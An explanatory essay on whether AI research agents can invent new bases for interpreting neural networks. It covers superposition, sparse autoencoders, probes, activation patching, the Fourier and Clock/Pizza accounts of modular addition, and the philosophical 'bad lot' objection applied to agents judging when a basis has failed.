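# Can AI research agents invent new ways to interpret neural networks?

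## How researchers explain the inside of a neural network

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain why a neural network behaves as it does. Mechanistic interpretability studies the calculations inside the network, rather than only its inputs and outputs as a behavioural study would. Engineers design the procedure that trains a network but not the method the network ends up using, which can be surprising. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Where a person would add and carry, the network had learned a strategy built on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

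For most of the field's history, people explained neural networks by hand. Language models now do some of this work. A research agent is a language model that plans experiments, runs them with software tools and interprets the results, over many steps. An interpretability agent is a research agent that studies another neural network. Such agents can already produce explanations, but it is much less clear whether they can produce a new way of explaining. Understanding that difference requires knowing what explanations of a network currently consist of.

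### Neurons, directions and superposition

Each layer of a neural network turns an input into a long list of numbers called activations, and a neuron is one position in such a list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal case with a neuron for "blue". Its activation is large at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and raising or lowering the activation shifts the output towards or away from blue things. Testing the effect on the output matters as much as finding the match with the word, because an activation can rise and fall with a concept without affecting what the network does.

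Some real neurons come close to this. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point to neurons in the early layers of the vision network InceptionV1 that respond to curves. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, imagine one that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. No coherent label fits such a neuron. Neurons that respond to only one kind of thing seem to be rare in large language models.

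One response is to look at directions instead of single neurons. A direction is a weighted combination of many neurons. The standard example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result near the list for "queen". The difference between the lists for "man" and "woman" gives a direction for gender, so no single position in the list has to represent it.

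In some layers, the individual positions have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you apply an invertible linear transformation, such as a rotation, to a word embedding and apply the inverse to the weights that read it, the new network computes exactly what the old one did, even though every position now holds a different number. In other layers, a nonlinear step acts on each position separately, which breaks the symmetry and makes concepts somewhat more likely to line up with neurons, though they often still don't.

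The main explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present together, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

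Packing five features into two neurons makes the features interfere with one another. They lie along the arms of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart, so a feature with strength 1 also registers as about 0.31 along each neighbouring arm and about −0.81 along the two far ones. A ReLU, a step that sets negative numbers to zero, removes the negative readings. The 0.31 readings remain, and the network has to work despite them or filter them out, but they do little harm as long as the features rarely occur together. Each neuron also responds to at least four of the five features, so someone who examined the neurons one at a time would find two polysemantic units and miss the five separate features.

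Real networks have far more than two dimensions, and the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. It is still unknown whether large language models use these directions in this way. Barez and colleagues call superposition a hypothesis and cite a 2024 result in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for every feature.

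### Tools for reading and testing activations

If superposition holds, it makes sense to go looking for the overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this with a second, small network. Its encoder turns a list of activations h into a much longer list of strengths, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength α by a direction φ from a learned dictionary and adds up the results:

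h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Training rewards a close copy that uses few nonzero strengths. Each dictionary entry is called a latent. Many researchers prefer that word to "feature", which has several meanings in the field. A latent is not guaranteed to match a concept the network uses, though some seem to. In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge and could steer what a language model wrote by injecting it into the model.

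A probe is a classifier, often a very simple one, that learns to predict a property chosen by the researcher from a network's activations. One group used probes to test whether a network trained on the board game Othello kept track of the board, and assumed that it would represent each square as black or white. As Mueller and colleagues recount, later work found that the network represents whether a square holds a piece belonging to the current player or the opponent, so the representation switches with every turn. Researchers can use a probe to test only for properties they have thought of. A probe also detects only a correlation, because information can be present in the activations without affecting the output.

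To find out what does affect the output, researchers intervene. Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another input. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a language model completes "the capital of France is" with "Paris". The experimenter repeats the run but overwrites one component's activation with the value recorded on "the capital of Italy is". If the answer moves towards "Rome", that component carries information about the country. Mueller and colleagues write the size of such an effect, the indirect effect, as

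IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

where x is the input, m a measure of the output (here, the probability of "Paris"), z the component, z₁ its ordinary value and z₂ the substitute. The choice of prompts limits what the experiment can reveal. Both answers are cities, so this pair cannot expose the components that settle that the answer should be a city.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that together carry out a task. One simple circuit in language models consists of two attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text. At each word, the first head records the word before it. The second head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and makes the model more likely to predict the word that followed it. If "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text and "Ada" appears again later, the two heads raise the probability of "Lovelace"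 as the next word.

### What an explanatory basis consists of

Each of these tools depends on a view of what an explanation of a network should consist of. An explanatory basis makes that view explicit by specifying units, rules for combining them, and a test of whether the resulting explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what the network computes rather than just sounding plausible. This definition follows Sharkey and colleagues' three steps of reverse engineering: break the network into parts, describe what the parts do and how they interact, and validate the description.

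| Basis | Units | Rules for combining them | Test of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Single positions in a layer's activations | The weights, by which one neuron excites or inhibits another | Predict the neuron's activation on new inputs; force it on or off and check the effect |
| SAE latents | Directions in a learned dictionary | A weighted sum in which few weights differ from zero | Put the reconstruction in place of the real activations and measure how much performance drops; suppress or amplify one latent |
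| Circuits | Attention heads, whole layers or SAE latents, as nodes of a graph | Directed edges, along which one node's output feeds another | Check that the circuit reproduces the network's behaviour on the task, that it has no idle nodes, and that nothing outside it matters |

Some tests are stricter than the ones in the table. For the curve neurons, one team wrote simple replacements by hand and substituted them for parts of the original network. This is about as direct a check as is possible when explaining a network neuron by neuron.

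The units and rules together determine the hypothesis space, which is the set of explanations that can be stated in the basis. The test then selects among those explanations, and even if it rejects them all, it cannot produce one outside that space. The choice of units matters because a circuit whose nodes are attention heads and one whose nodes are SAE latents are explanations in different vocabularies, even for the same task. The rules also matter. Some language models encode the days of the week as seven directions arranged in a circle within a two-dimensional plane. A list of seven latents could include every day but omit that Sunday is next to Monday. Adding a rule about how directions lie relative to one another enlarges the hypothesis space without changing the directions.

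When a hypothesis about a network's parts fails its test, Sharkey and colleagues say researchers can either look for a better hypothesis or look for a better way to divide the network into parts. Most automated work so far has focused on the hypotheses.

### From neuron labels to agents that run experiments

In 1986 David Rumelhart and his co-authors could explain a trained network by inspecting each of its weights and activations. Mueller and colleagues call this work arguably the first mechanistic interpretability study. Language models soon grew far too large to inspect this way, and in 2023 Bills and colleagues used one language model to label the neurons of another.

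Barez and colleagues describe the current form of the procedure, which is used on SAE latents as well as neurons. An explainer model reads texts on which a unit is strongly active and writes a short description, such as "responds to Python code for reading and writing files". A simulator model then uses the description to predict the unit's activations on new text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In its basic form, the procedure is a single pass in which the explainer works only from the examples it receives and does not design experiments to distinguish between descriptions that fit those examples equally well.

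In the same year, a program called ACDC automated one step in finding circuits, the search for the components involved in a task. People still had to define the task beforehand and work out afterwards what each component did.

An interpretability agent also runs experiments. It forms a hypothesis, designs a test, reads the result and revises the hypothesis, repeating these steps until it has an answer it can defend. *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), describes an early agent of this kind from late 2023. The researchers gave it artificial neurons whose true behaviour they knew. In the laboratory's illustration, the agent tries "tree", "happiness" and "car", notices that "car" produces the strongest response, and compares cars with planes and boats. It concludes that the neuron selects for road transport. This is close to the correct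 label, "ground transportation", and another round testing the word "train" would have improved the answer.

The laboratory's next agent, MAIA, worked on vision models and could make its own test images. MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* follows it through one neuron:

1. MAIA retrieves the images that activate the neuron most. They show people in formal clothes and close-ups of chins and necks.
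2. It lists hypotheses: facial expressions, chins, neckties.
3. It generates and edits images to test each hypothesis separately. Adding a bow tie to a picture of a face increases the neuron's response.
4. It revises its description in the light of the results and designs further tests where it needs them.

Chins and neckties appear together in the first set of images, so those images could not settle the question. The edited image separates the two. But the loop does not guarantee a correct interpretation, and MAIA sometimes confirmed a first guess that was wrong.

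By 2026 agents had more tools. Barez and colleagues describe systems that can choose when to use probes, SAEs, circuit discovery and model editing. Suppose a model conceals a gender bias. An agent can train a probe to check whether the activations contain gender information, turn the probe into a direction, add that direction to the activations and see whether the output changes. It picks the layers and text positions itself. This agent has considerable freedom in designing experiments but very little in choosing the concepts it works with, because people supplied the probes, the directions and the idea of looking for them.

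### Searching a basis, improving its tools, proposing a new one

An agent that explains a network may therefore be doing one of three different things, and only some of them count as inventing a new way to interpret networks.

One way to explain a network is to search within a basis, which is a chosen type of unit such as neurons or directions. Mueller and colleagues separate this search from the choice of basis. A researcher first chooses a type of unit, then looks for the particular units that matter for a task. The researcher can check every neuron because there are finitely many, but there are infinitely many possible directions, so searching them requires optimisation and usually extra parameters that the original network does not contain. In both cases, the researcher knows in advance what kind of answer the search will give. Finding the bow-tie neuron was a search of this kind, and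 so was the revised reading of the Othello board, which replaced one labelling of the squares with another.

The agent may instead improve the tools used with a basis. Exact activation patching requires a separate run of the network for every component tested. Attribution patching, a method developed by human researchers, uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once in a small, fixed number of passes. This makes the search faster but less accurate, and the explanations have the same form as before.

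Proposing a new basis means changing the units or the rules so that people can state explanations they could not state before. The move from neurons to directions was one such change. Mueller and colleagues think that better units almost certainly exist but have not yet been discovered. Sharkey and colleagues add that automation alone will not be enough, because a fully automated version of today's methods would still not explain model behaviour satisfactorily.

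The evidence needed depends on the claim. If the claim is that an agent searched well, its explanation should predict activations on inputs the agent never saw and hold up when researchers intervene on the network, or, for artificial neurons, match the known answer. A tool claimed to be better has to beat the old one on the same units and by the same measure in a held-out test, meaning one that uses data or tasks that played no part in the new tool's development.

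Neither result would establish a new basis. Anyone proposing one has to show that the old units could not express the explanation, not just that the search missed it, and that the new units capture something the network computes. The familiar scores are of limited help because many apply to only one type of unit. Reconstruction error, for example, is very informative for an SAE but meaningless for a single neuron. Researchers can still compare different types of unit, for example by measuring how well two circuits with different kinds of node reproduce the same behaviour. Mueller and colleagues found in 2024 that few studies did this, and that most compared a method only with others that used the same units.

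## What it means for an explanatory basis to fail

An agent that has tried many explanations of a network without success cannot tell from the failures alone whether to keep searching or to change its basis, the units in which it expresses explanations. The same failures could arise in four situations. The right explanation may be in the hypothesis space but untested. The basis may suit only part of the network's behaviour. The basis may be wrong, meaning that a short explanation exists but only in other units. Or no short explanation may exist in any units, as when a network has memorised its training examples and works like a lookup table.

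The word "short" matters because some bases can describe anything at sufficient length. In the neuron basis, for example, a table of every neuron's activation on every input is a perfectly accurate description. For the small network described below, which has 512 neurons and 12,769 possible inputs, that table would hold about 6.5 million numbers, and nobody would learn how the network works from reading it. A basis like this fails when every faithful explanation in it is nearly as long as the raw record. An SAE's dictionary can fail more simply, by leaving out something that no combination of its latents can restore.

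More searching is the right response when a hypothesis is still untested, but replacing a wrong basis requires a new concept, which is much harder to produce. Aguilar and Aguirre argue in *How are Scientific Concepts Birthed?* (2025) that machine-learning systems for scientific discovery have mostly solved problems that people defined in advance. It therefore helps to know which observations would distinguish a wrong basis from an untested hypothesis.

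| Situations to separate | Observation that separates them |
|---|---|
| Untested hypothesis or partial basis | Search the same units further. If a new hypothesis also removes the leftover errors, the basis was sufficient. If the errors stay confined to certain inputs or components, it is probably partial. |
| Untested hypothesis or wrong basis | A short, faithful explanation in the old units shows that the search had missed it. A much shorter one in new units, which becomes long again when translated back, points to a wrong basis. |
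| Untested hypothesis or no short explanation | Try the network on inputs absent from its training data. Success means that it uses some regularity, which an explanation could state. |
| Partial basis or wrong basis | Replace the explained components with the values the explanation predicts. If performance holds, the basis is right about those components. If it collapses, the fit was superficial. |
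| Partial basis or no short explanation | Try new inputs of the unexplained kind. Success means there is still a regularity to find, while failure suggests memorised exceptions. |
| Wrong basis or no short explanation | Rewrite the same activations in other units. A wrong basis gives way to a shorter account in some of them, and a lookup table stays long in all of them. |

These observations are not equally conclusive. If a researcher finds a hypothesis that works, that proves the problem was only that nobody had tested it, but a failed search cannot prove that no short explanation exists. A network that succeeds on new inputs is not a pure lookup table, though it might still use thousands of small rules that no change of units would condense.

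### Modular addition and the Fourier basis

The best-known successful change of basis comes from modular addition, the clock arithmetic mentioned earlier. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a very small network of the same type as today's language models, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs. The network quickly got those right but failed on the rest, and it needed about 10,000 passes through the data to get nearly all of the others right too. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

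The trained network's neurons are hard to interpret individually. If you plot a neuron's activation for every pair of inputs, you get ripples across a 113-by-113 grid. In one neuron, the ripples repeat about every 2.7 numbers, so the inputs that activate it most share no property with an everyday name, such as being even or large. An agent that labels neurons from their strongest examples would find no suitable label.

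A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each wave. The team applied it to the lists of numbers by which the network represents its inputs. Of 56 possible frequencies, six had noticeable strength, and the later parts of the network made significant use of only five. Each of those frequencies places the numbers around a circle, with the number a at the angle wa, where w is 360 degrees times the frequency divided by 113. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

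cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Adding numbers becomes adding angles, and going past the end of the circle takes care of the remainder. With a modulus of 12 and a frequency of 1, each step is 30 degrees, as on a clock face, and you can do the sum 5 + 9 by hand:

1. The number 5 sits at 150 degrees, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. The number 9 sits at 270 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine −1.
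2. The cosine of the summed angle is (−0.87 × 0) − (0.5 × −1) = 0.5.
3. The sine of the summed angle is (0.5 × 0) + (−0.87 × −1) = 0.87.
4. The angle with cosine 0.5 and sine 0.87 is 60 degrees, which is the position of 2. And 5 + 9 = 14, which leaves 2 after division by 12.

The network scores each candidate answer c as cos(w(a + b − c)) and picks the highest. In the clock example, the correct answer, 2, scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, opposite it on the circle, scores −1. The correct answer leads by only 0.13, and with a modulus of 113 a single frequency would give it a lead of about 0.0015. Extra frequencies widen the gap. Adding the scores from a frequency of 5 in the clock example raises the correct answer to 2 and lowers its neighbours to 0, while the closest rivals, candidates 0 and 4, reach only 1.

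Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the network works this way. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in a single frequency. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formula's values raised the network's error measure by only 3% and did not affect its accuracy. The whole output depended on ten directions in the neurons' activations, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Removing those directions made the network do worse than random guessing.

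The other 79 neurons did not meet the same standard, so this is also a mild case of a partial basis. Neurons were still useful as units to some extent, since most of them carried just one frequency. But the neuron-by-neuron view had no way to describe what each neuron did in terms of waves.

The same network also illustrates the lack of a short explanation. For roughly the first 1,400 passes, it was memorising and did not use the five frequencies to produce its answers. A researcher examining it then would have found little beyond a table of about 3,800 sums, and would have been wrong to draw conclusions from it about the later network.

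The Fourier basis has held up in other networks that do the same task. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating model that adds numbers shown as pictures. But *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition. It proposes a more general scheme and applies it to permutations (reorderings of a list). *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) recounts that another team then examined networks trained under identical conditions and found a different mechanism.

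### Clock and Pizza

Even in the right basis, a good explanation of one network can be wrong for another that gives the same answers. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of network to add modulo 59. Both placed the numbers on circles. The networks with ordinary attention appeared to add angles as described above, a method the team called the Clock algorithm. Those with fixed attention appeared to use a previously undescribed method, which the team called Pizza.

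Pizza takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face of radius 1, the pairs 0 + 2 and 5 + 9 both give 2. The midpoint of 0 and 2 lies at 30 degrees, 0.87 from the centre, and the midpoint of 5 and 9 lies at 210 degrees, 0.5 from the centre. Both midpoints are on one straight line through the centre, and that line identifies the answer. The pair 4 + 10 also gives 2, but the two numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, where the lines for all the answers cross. Pizza cannot solve that sum with one circle, so the network has to rely on its other frequencies.

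The two algorithms therefore give different scores to a candidate answer c:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from a network with fixed attention and compared its outputs with both formulas. The Clock formula accounted for about 75% of the variation and the Pizza formula for about 99%. They also compared the gradients for the two inputs, which measure how much the output shifts when an input changes slightly. Pizza treats its two inputs symmetrically, while Clock generally does not. The gradients were 99% similar in the fixed-attention network and 33% similar in the ordinary one.

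The basis was fine, but the better hypothesis was untested. An agent that knew only the Clock formula could easily have taken 75% to mean that its basis covered three-quarters of the behaviour. The errors were a clue, because they depended on the difference between the two inputs, which does not appear in the Clock formula.

Later researchers dispute the contrast between Clock and Pizza. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) grouped together all the neurons that shared a frequency and studied the shape that each group's activations formed. Across hundreds of trained networks, the supposed Clock and Pizza designs produced nearly the same shape, a flat disc, as Pizza predicts. So did one of the Clock networks that Zhong's team had published. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that Clock is possible in theory but does not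 arise in practice. McCracken and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, make the milder claim that Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out one abstract algorithm, in which each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates and the sets overlap at the correct one.

Both papers cover only modular addition, and their mathematics assumes that neurons follow simple wave formulas, an assumption the experiments largely support. Still, analyzing groups of neurons instead of single neurons was enough to reopen a question that had seemed settled.

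### The best of a bad lot

Until 2023 nobody could have tested the Pizza hypothesis, because nobody had thought of it. Philosophers of science know this difficulty from debates about inference to the best explanation, the practice of accepting whichever available hypothesis explains the evidence best. Bas van Fraassen objected in 1989 that the chosen hypothesis may be only "the best of a bad lot". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), the practice is reliable only if the best explanation we have thought of is usually also the best we could have thought of, and we have hardly ever considered all the possibilities. *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997), which van Fraassen co-wrote, argues that the objection stands even if the best of all possible explanations is generally true.

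Kyle Stanford later drew the same worry from the history of science. Scientists have repeatedly settled on a theory without thinking of alternatives that fit their evidence equally well and that later scientists accepted. This problem of unconceived alternatives threatens any argument by elimination, because ruling out every rival on a list supports the remaining theory only if the list was complete.

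A small calculation shows how much can depend on this. Suppose an agent is considering three mechanisms for some behaviour. It gives each a prior probability of 0.3 and keeps 0.1 for "something else", which statisticians call a catch-all hypothesis. It then runs an experiment. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the result that the agent observed. Bayes's theorem multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides by the total:

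| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Share without the catch-all | Share with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism 1 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.0030 | 77% | 13% |
| Mechanism 2 | 0.3 | 0.002 | 0.0006 | 15% | 3% |
| Mechanism 3 | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 8% | 1% |
| Something else | 0.1 | 0.2 (assumed) | 0.0200 | – | 84% |

The experiment favours mechanism 1 over mechanism 2 by five to one, and the two had equal priors, so mechanism 1 looks like a fairly safe conclusion if the agent leaves out the catch-all. Adding the catch-all doesn't change that ratio, but it greatly lowers the absolute probability of both mechanisms, so the agent should mostly believe that the answer is missing from its list.

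The weak point is the likelihood of 0.2 for "something else". A mechanism that nobody has described makes no predictions, so it's unclear what could justify this number or any other. Mechanism 1 would have a probability of 75% if that likelihood were 0.001, and 3% if it were 1. The statistician George Barnard raised this objection with Dennis Lindley, a leading Bayesian, in an exchange that the web post *G.A. Barnard* (2017) reproduces. Barnard argued that when alternatives are unspecified, the total in Bayes's theorem is no longer fixed, so nobody can compare probabilities from different experiments.

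A catch-all does not work well enough just because you can honestly call it improbable, contrary to one reply from the same discussion, recorded in an earlier post, *G.A. Barnard* (2015). Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*, imagine an urn of a quadrillion balls. Under theory A, which has a prior of about one half, every ball is marked A except one, which is marked Z. Other theories are the same but with a different letter in place of A. Under a last theory, with a prior of about 15 in a billion, every ball is marked Z. If you draw a Z, the probability of theory A should fall below one in a million. If you had left out the last theory, it would stay at about one half.

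Fitelson and Thomason conclude that you can ignore unknown theories only if you are certain that none of them explains the evidence or if some known theory already gives it a reasonably high likelihood. The second condition is useful to an agent because it concerns hypotheses the agent already has. Suppose mechanism 1 had a likelihood of 0.5 instead of 0.01. Its probability would then be 88% if the catch-all's likelihood was 0.2, and still 60% if the catch-all predicted the result with certainty. The catch-all's unknown likelihood mattered so much in the original example because the best likelihood among the known mechanisms was only 0.01.

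Lindley's own answer was to treat the probabilities as conditional, so the 77% is the probability of mechanism 1 if one of the three mechanisms is right. The agent can also make a rougher estimate for the catch-all, "something else". In this example, the catch-all becomes more probable than mechanism 1 once its likelihood exceeds 0.03, so the agent only has to judge whether that likelihood is above or below 0.03. This is still a judgement, but it's easier to defend than a precise figure.

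Other replies change the rule of inference. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, would allow an inference to the best explanation only when the investigator has justified beliefs about the whole set of easily available explanations, which usually happens late in an inquiry. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, distinguishes such revisions from attempts to show that van Fraassen's objection is mistaken. Davey's condition seems more practical for an interpretability agent, though it is demanding because, before announcing a mechanism, the agent would need some evidence about how thoroughly it had searched.

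### Signals that a basis has failed

An agent has to decide when to stop searching and question its units. Several signals could prompt that decision, but any of them can be misleading.

Errors that follow a pattern are the most informative, because if an explanation were complete apart from noise, its errors would not depend systematically on the inputs. But a pattern shows only that something is missing, not that the basis is at fault. The errors of the Clock formula followed a pattern, and explaining them required a different hypothesis in the same units. A fit that accounts for 75% of the variation can also be deceptive, because it sounds respectable.

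The agent might also notice that even its best hypothesis gives the evidence a low likelihood. This is not enough to reject the hypothesis, because a detailed record has a low likelihood under any hypothesis, including the true one. A fair coin, for example, has about one chance in a million of producing any particular sequence of 20 tosses. The agent should therefore simulate data from its hypothesis and check whether the real data look unusual by comparison.

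Another sign that a basis is failing is that small changes have stopped helping. Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, compares science to an optimiser stuck in a local minimum, where small changes bring little improvement but a very different framework would do better. Mabrok supports this analogy with historical cases but does not offer a test. A search can also get stuck inside a good basis, particularly if the agent keeps proposing variations on the same few ideas.

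Interventions may have erratic effects. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists three symptoms: changing one feature alters several behaviours, the same change has different effects on similar inputs, and several features seem to control the same behaviour. Any of these could mean that the units do not match the network's own parts, but it could also mean that a unit has the wrong label. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data contain only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that switches on the masculine form could be responding to "doctor" or to "male", and an agent that chose the wrong word would get confusing results on new text. The neuron may still be a good unit, in which case the agent would need better examples to label it correctly.

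If an agent's explanations differ between networks trained on modular addition, the agent would often be wrong to suspect that its units are arbitrary. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains that a network's random starting values determine which frequencies it adopts. Two networks can therefore use the same method with no frequency in common. To account for this, *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) first measures how far networks agree when only their starting values differ, then uses that level of agreement as the baseline for other comparisons.

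The strongest sign that a basis has failed is a rival basis that gives a shorter explanation and passes the same tests, but the agent can't have this evidence until someone invents the rival. Even then, the improvement may come only from having more units to choose from. *Grokking Can Be Steered* includes a suitable control for the Fourier case. It compares a network's accuracy when only its strongest frequencies are kept with its accuracy when the same number are kept at random.

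## What current interpretability tools assume and what they miss

An agent's tools usually determine the terms in which it explains a network. If it runs a sparse autoencoder (SAE), its explanations will consist of latents, whether or not latents suit the network. Each of the main tools works only under certain conditions, and research from 2025 and 2026 gives some idea of what happens when a network does not meet them.

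### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers train an SAE to minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly it is doing. For one list of activations h, a common version is

L = ‖h − (b + α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …)‖² + λ(α₁ + α₂ + …)

The squared term measures the difference between the real activations and the SAE's copy of them. That copy is the weighted sum of directions introduced earlier plus a constant list of numbers, b. The strengths cannot be negative, and λ sets how heavily the loss penalises them. Training lowers the average of L over a very large number of activations.

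The penalty makes the strengths slightly too low. Suppose a single latent could copy some activations perfectly with a strength of 1, and λ is 0.2. At strength α, the loss is (1 − α)² + 0.2α, which is lowest at α = 0.9. Many newer SAEs avoid this by using a TopK rule, which keeps the k latents with the highest scores on each input and sets the rest to zero.

Both versions assume that each concept is a direction, and that more of a concept means moving further along it. They also assume that concepts combine by addition and that only a few are active at once. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that achieving a low loss and recovering the network's own concepts are separate goals.

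The results of a TopK sparse autoencoder (SAE) depend heavily on k, the number of features it allows to be active at once. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, in which the number active at once varied. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the features when k was 20 but only 23.4% when k was 50. In a language model, nobody knows the right k or has a list of the true features to check against.

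The preference for few active latents can also make an inactive latent misleading. Suppose one latent responds to dogs and another to poodles. At the word "poodle", the training penalty is lower if the poodle latent also carries the general dog information than if both latents are active, so training may leave the dog latent inactive. Researchers call this absorption. An agent would be wrong to conclude from the inactive dog latent that the text doesn't mention a dog.

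Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of SAEs and weighted each latent by its share of the total activation. In dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten most frequently active supplied a median of 7.8% of the total, and over 30% in some SAEs. The latents with the largest shares were also harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another. Most evaluations score an SAE by averaging over all its latents, which can hide this.

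A sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) reconstruction of a model's activations is also never complete. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) found that public SAEs for three small language models left between 6% and 22% of the variance in the activations unexplained. The unexplained part could be noise, rare concepts missing from the SAE's dictionary, or structure that no short list of directions can capture.

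### Seven weekdays on a circle

Curved structure can defeat an SAE even when its copy is perfect. As mentioned earlier, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Seven equal steps around a circle are about 51.4 degrees each. If Monday sits at 0 degrees on a circle of radius 1, two numbers give the position of every day:

| Day | Angle | Across | Up | Total strength with 4 latents | Total strength with 7 latents |
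|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | 0.62 | 0.78 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | −0.22 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1 |
| Thursday | 154.3° | −0.90 | 0.43 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Friday | 205.7° | −0.90 | −0.43 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Saturday | 257.1° | −0.22 | −0.97 | 1.20 | 1 |
| Sunday | 308.6° | 0.62 | −0.78 | 1.41 | 1 |

An SAE could copy these positions exactly with four latents that point right, left, up and down. Two would not be enough, because strengths cannot be negative. With four latents, most days need two active at once, and the strengths add up to 1.27 on average. The SAE could also copy the positions exactly with seven latents, one pointing at each day, and the strengths would always add up to 1. The penalty therefore favours seven latents, as would a TopK rule with k set to 1.

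A researcher would see seven tidy latents with obvious labels, but the labels omit the rule that makes the circle useful. To find the day three days later, a network can turn the circle by 154.3 degrees, which takes Monday to Thursday. The same turn takes Saturday to 411.4 degrees, which is 51.4 degrees past a full turn, the position of Tuesday. Described in latents, which are the wrong basis here, this operation becomes a table of seven separate links, one for each starting day, and covering all seven possible shifts takes 49.

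A researcher who thought to measure the angles between the seven directions could still recover the circle. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe newer designs whose units are planes or curved surfaces instead of single directions. Such a design can help an agent, but somebody first has to suspect that kind of shape is there.

Circles may also be one reason SAEs trained on the same data can learn different latents, an instability that Barez and colleagues list among the failures of SAEs. Suppose a circle represents the time of day, with activations spread evenly around it. Rotating every latent on the circle by 10 degrees would leave the average loss unchanged, so training would not favor the original set or the rotated one. Two runs with different random starting values could therefore share no latents on that circle.

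### Circuits and attribution graphs

Circuit methods study how parts of a network affect one another, so in principle they could find the rule that rotates the circle. But the researcher has to choose the parts first. If the parts are attention heads, a head that does two jobs appears as a single node. If they are SAE latents, the circuit has all the problems described above, and the weekday rule appears as dozens of links.

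The result also depends on the comparison input, which supplies the replacement values for activation patching. With the earlier prompts about France and Italy, the circuit leaves out any component that recognises a question about capitals, because such a component behaves the same way on both prompts. Replacement values from "the colour of grass is" would reveal that component, along with all the components that distinguish countries from grass. Each circuit explains a difference between two particular inputs, so an agent that reports "the circuit for capitals" without naming the comparison input is claiming more than it tested.

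Even a strong effect does not prove that the network normally uses the patched direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2024 counterexample that works even with two neurons. One neuron is 1 on input A and −1 on input B, but no later part of the network reads it. The other is 0 on both inputs, and later parts do read it. The diagonal direction weights both neurons equally. Patching in its value from B during a run on A changes the activations from (1, 0) to (0, −1). The output changes because of the second neuron, which plays no part in either ordinary run. Conversely, if a network computes something by two routes, removing one may change nothing even though the network was using it.

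Circuits made of latents must also deal with the SAE's error term, the real activations minus the copy. Suppose a researcher switches off a latent and passes the edited copy to the rest of the network. The error term disappears as well, so the measured effect mixes the edit with the damage done by an imperfect copy. To avoid this, the researcher can add only the intended change to the real activations:

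h′ = h + (α′ − α)φ

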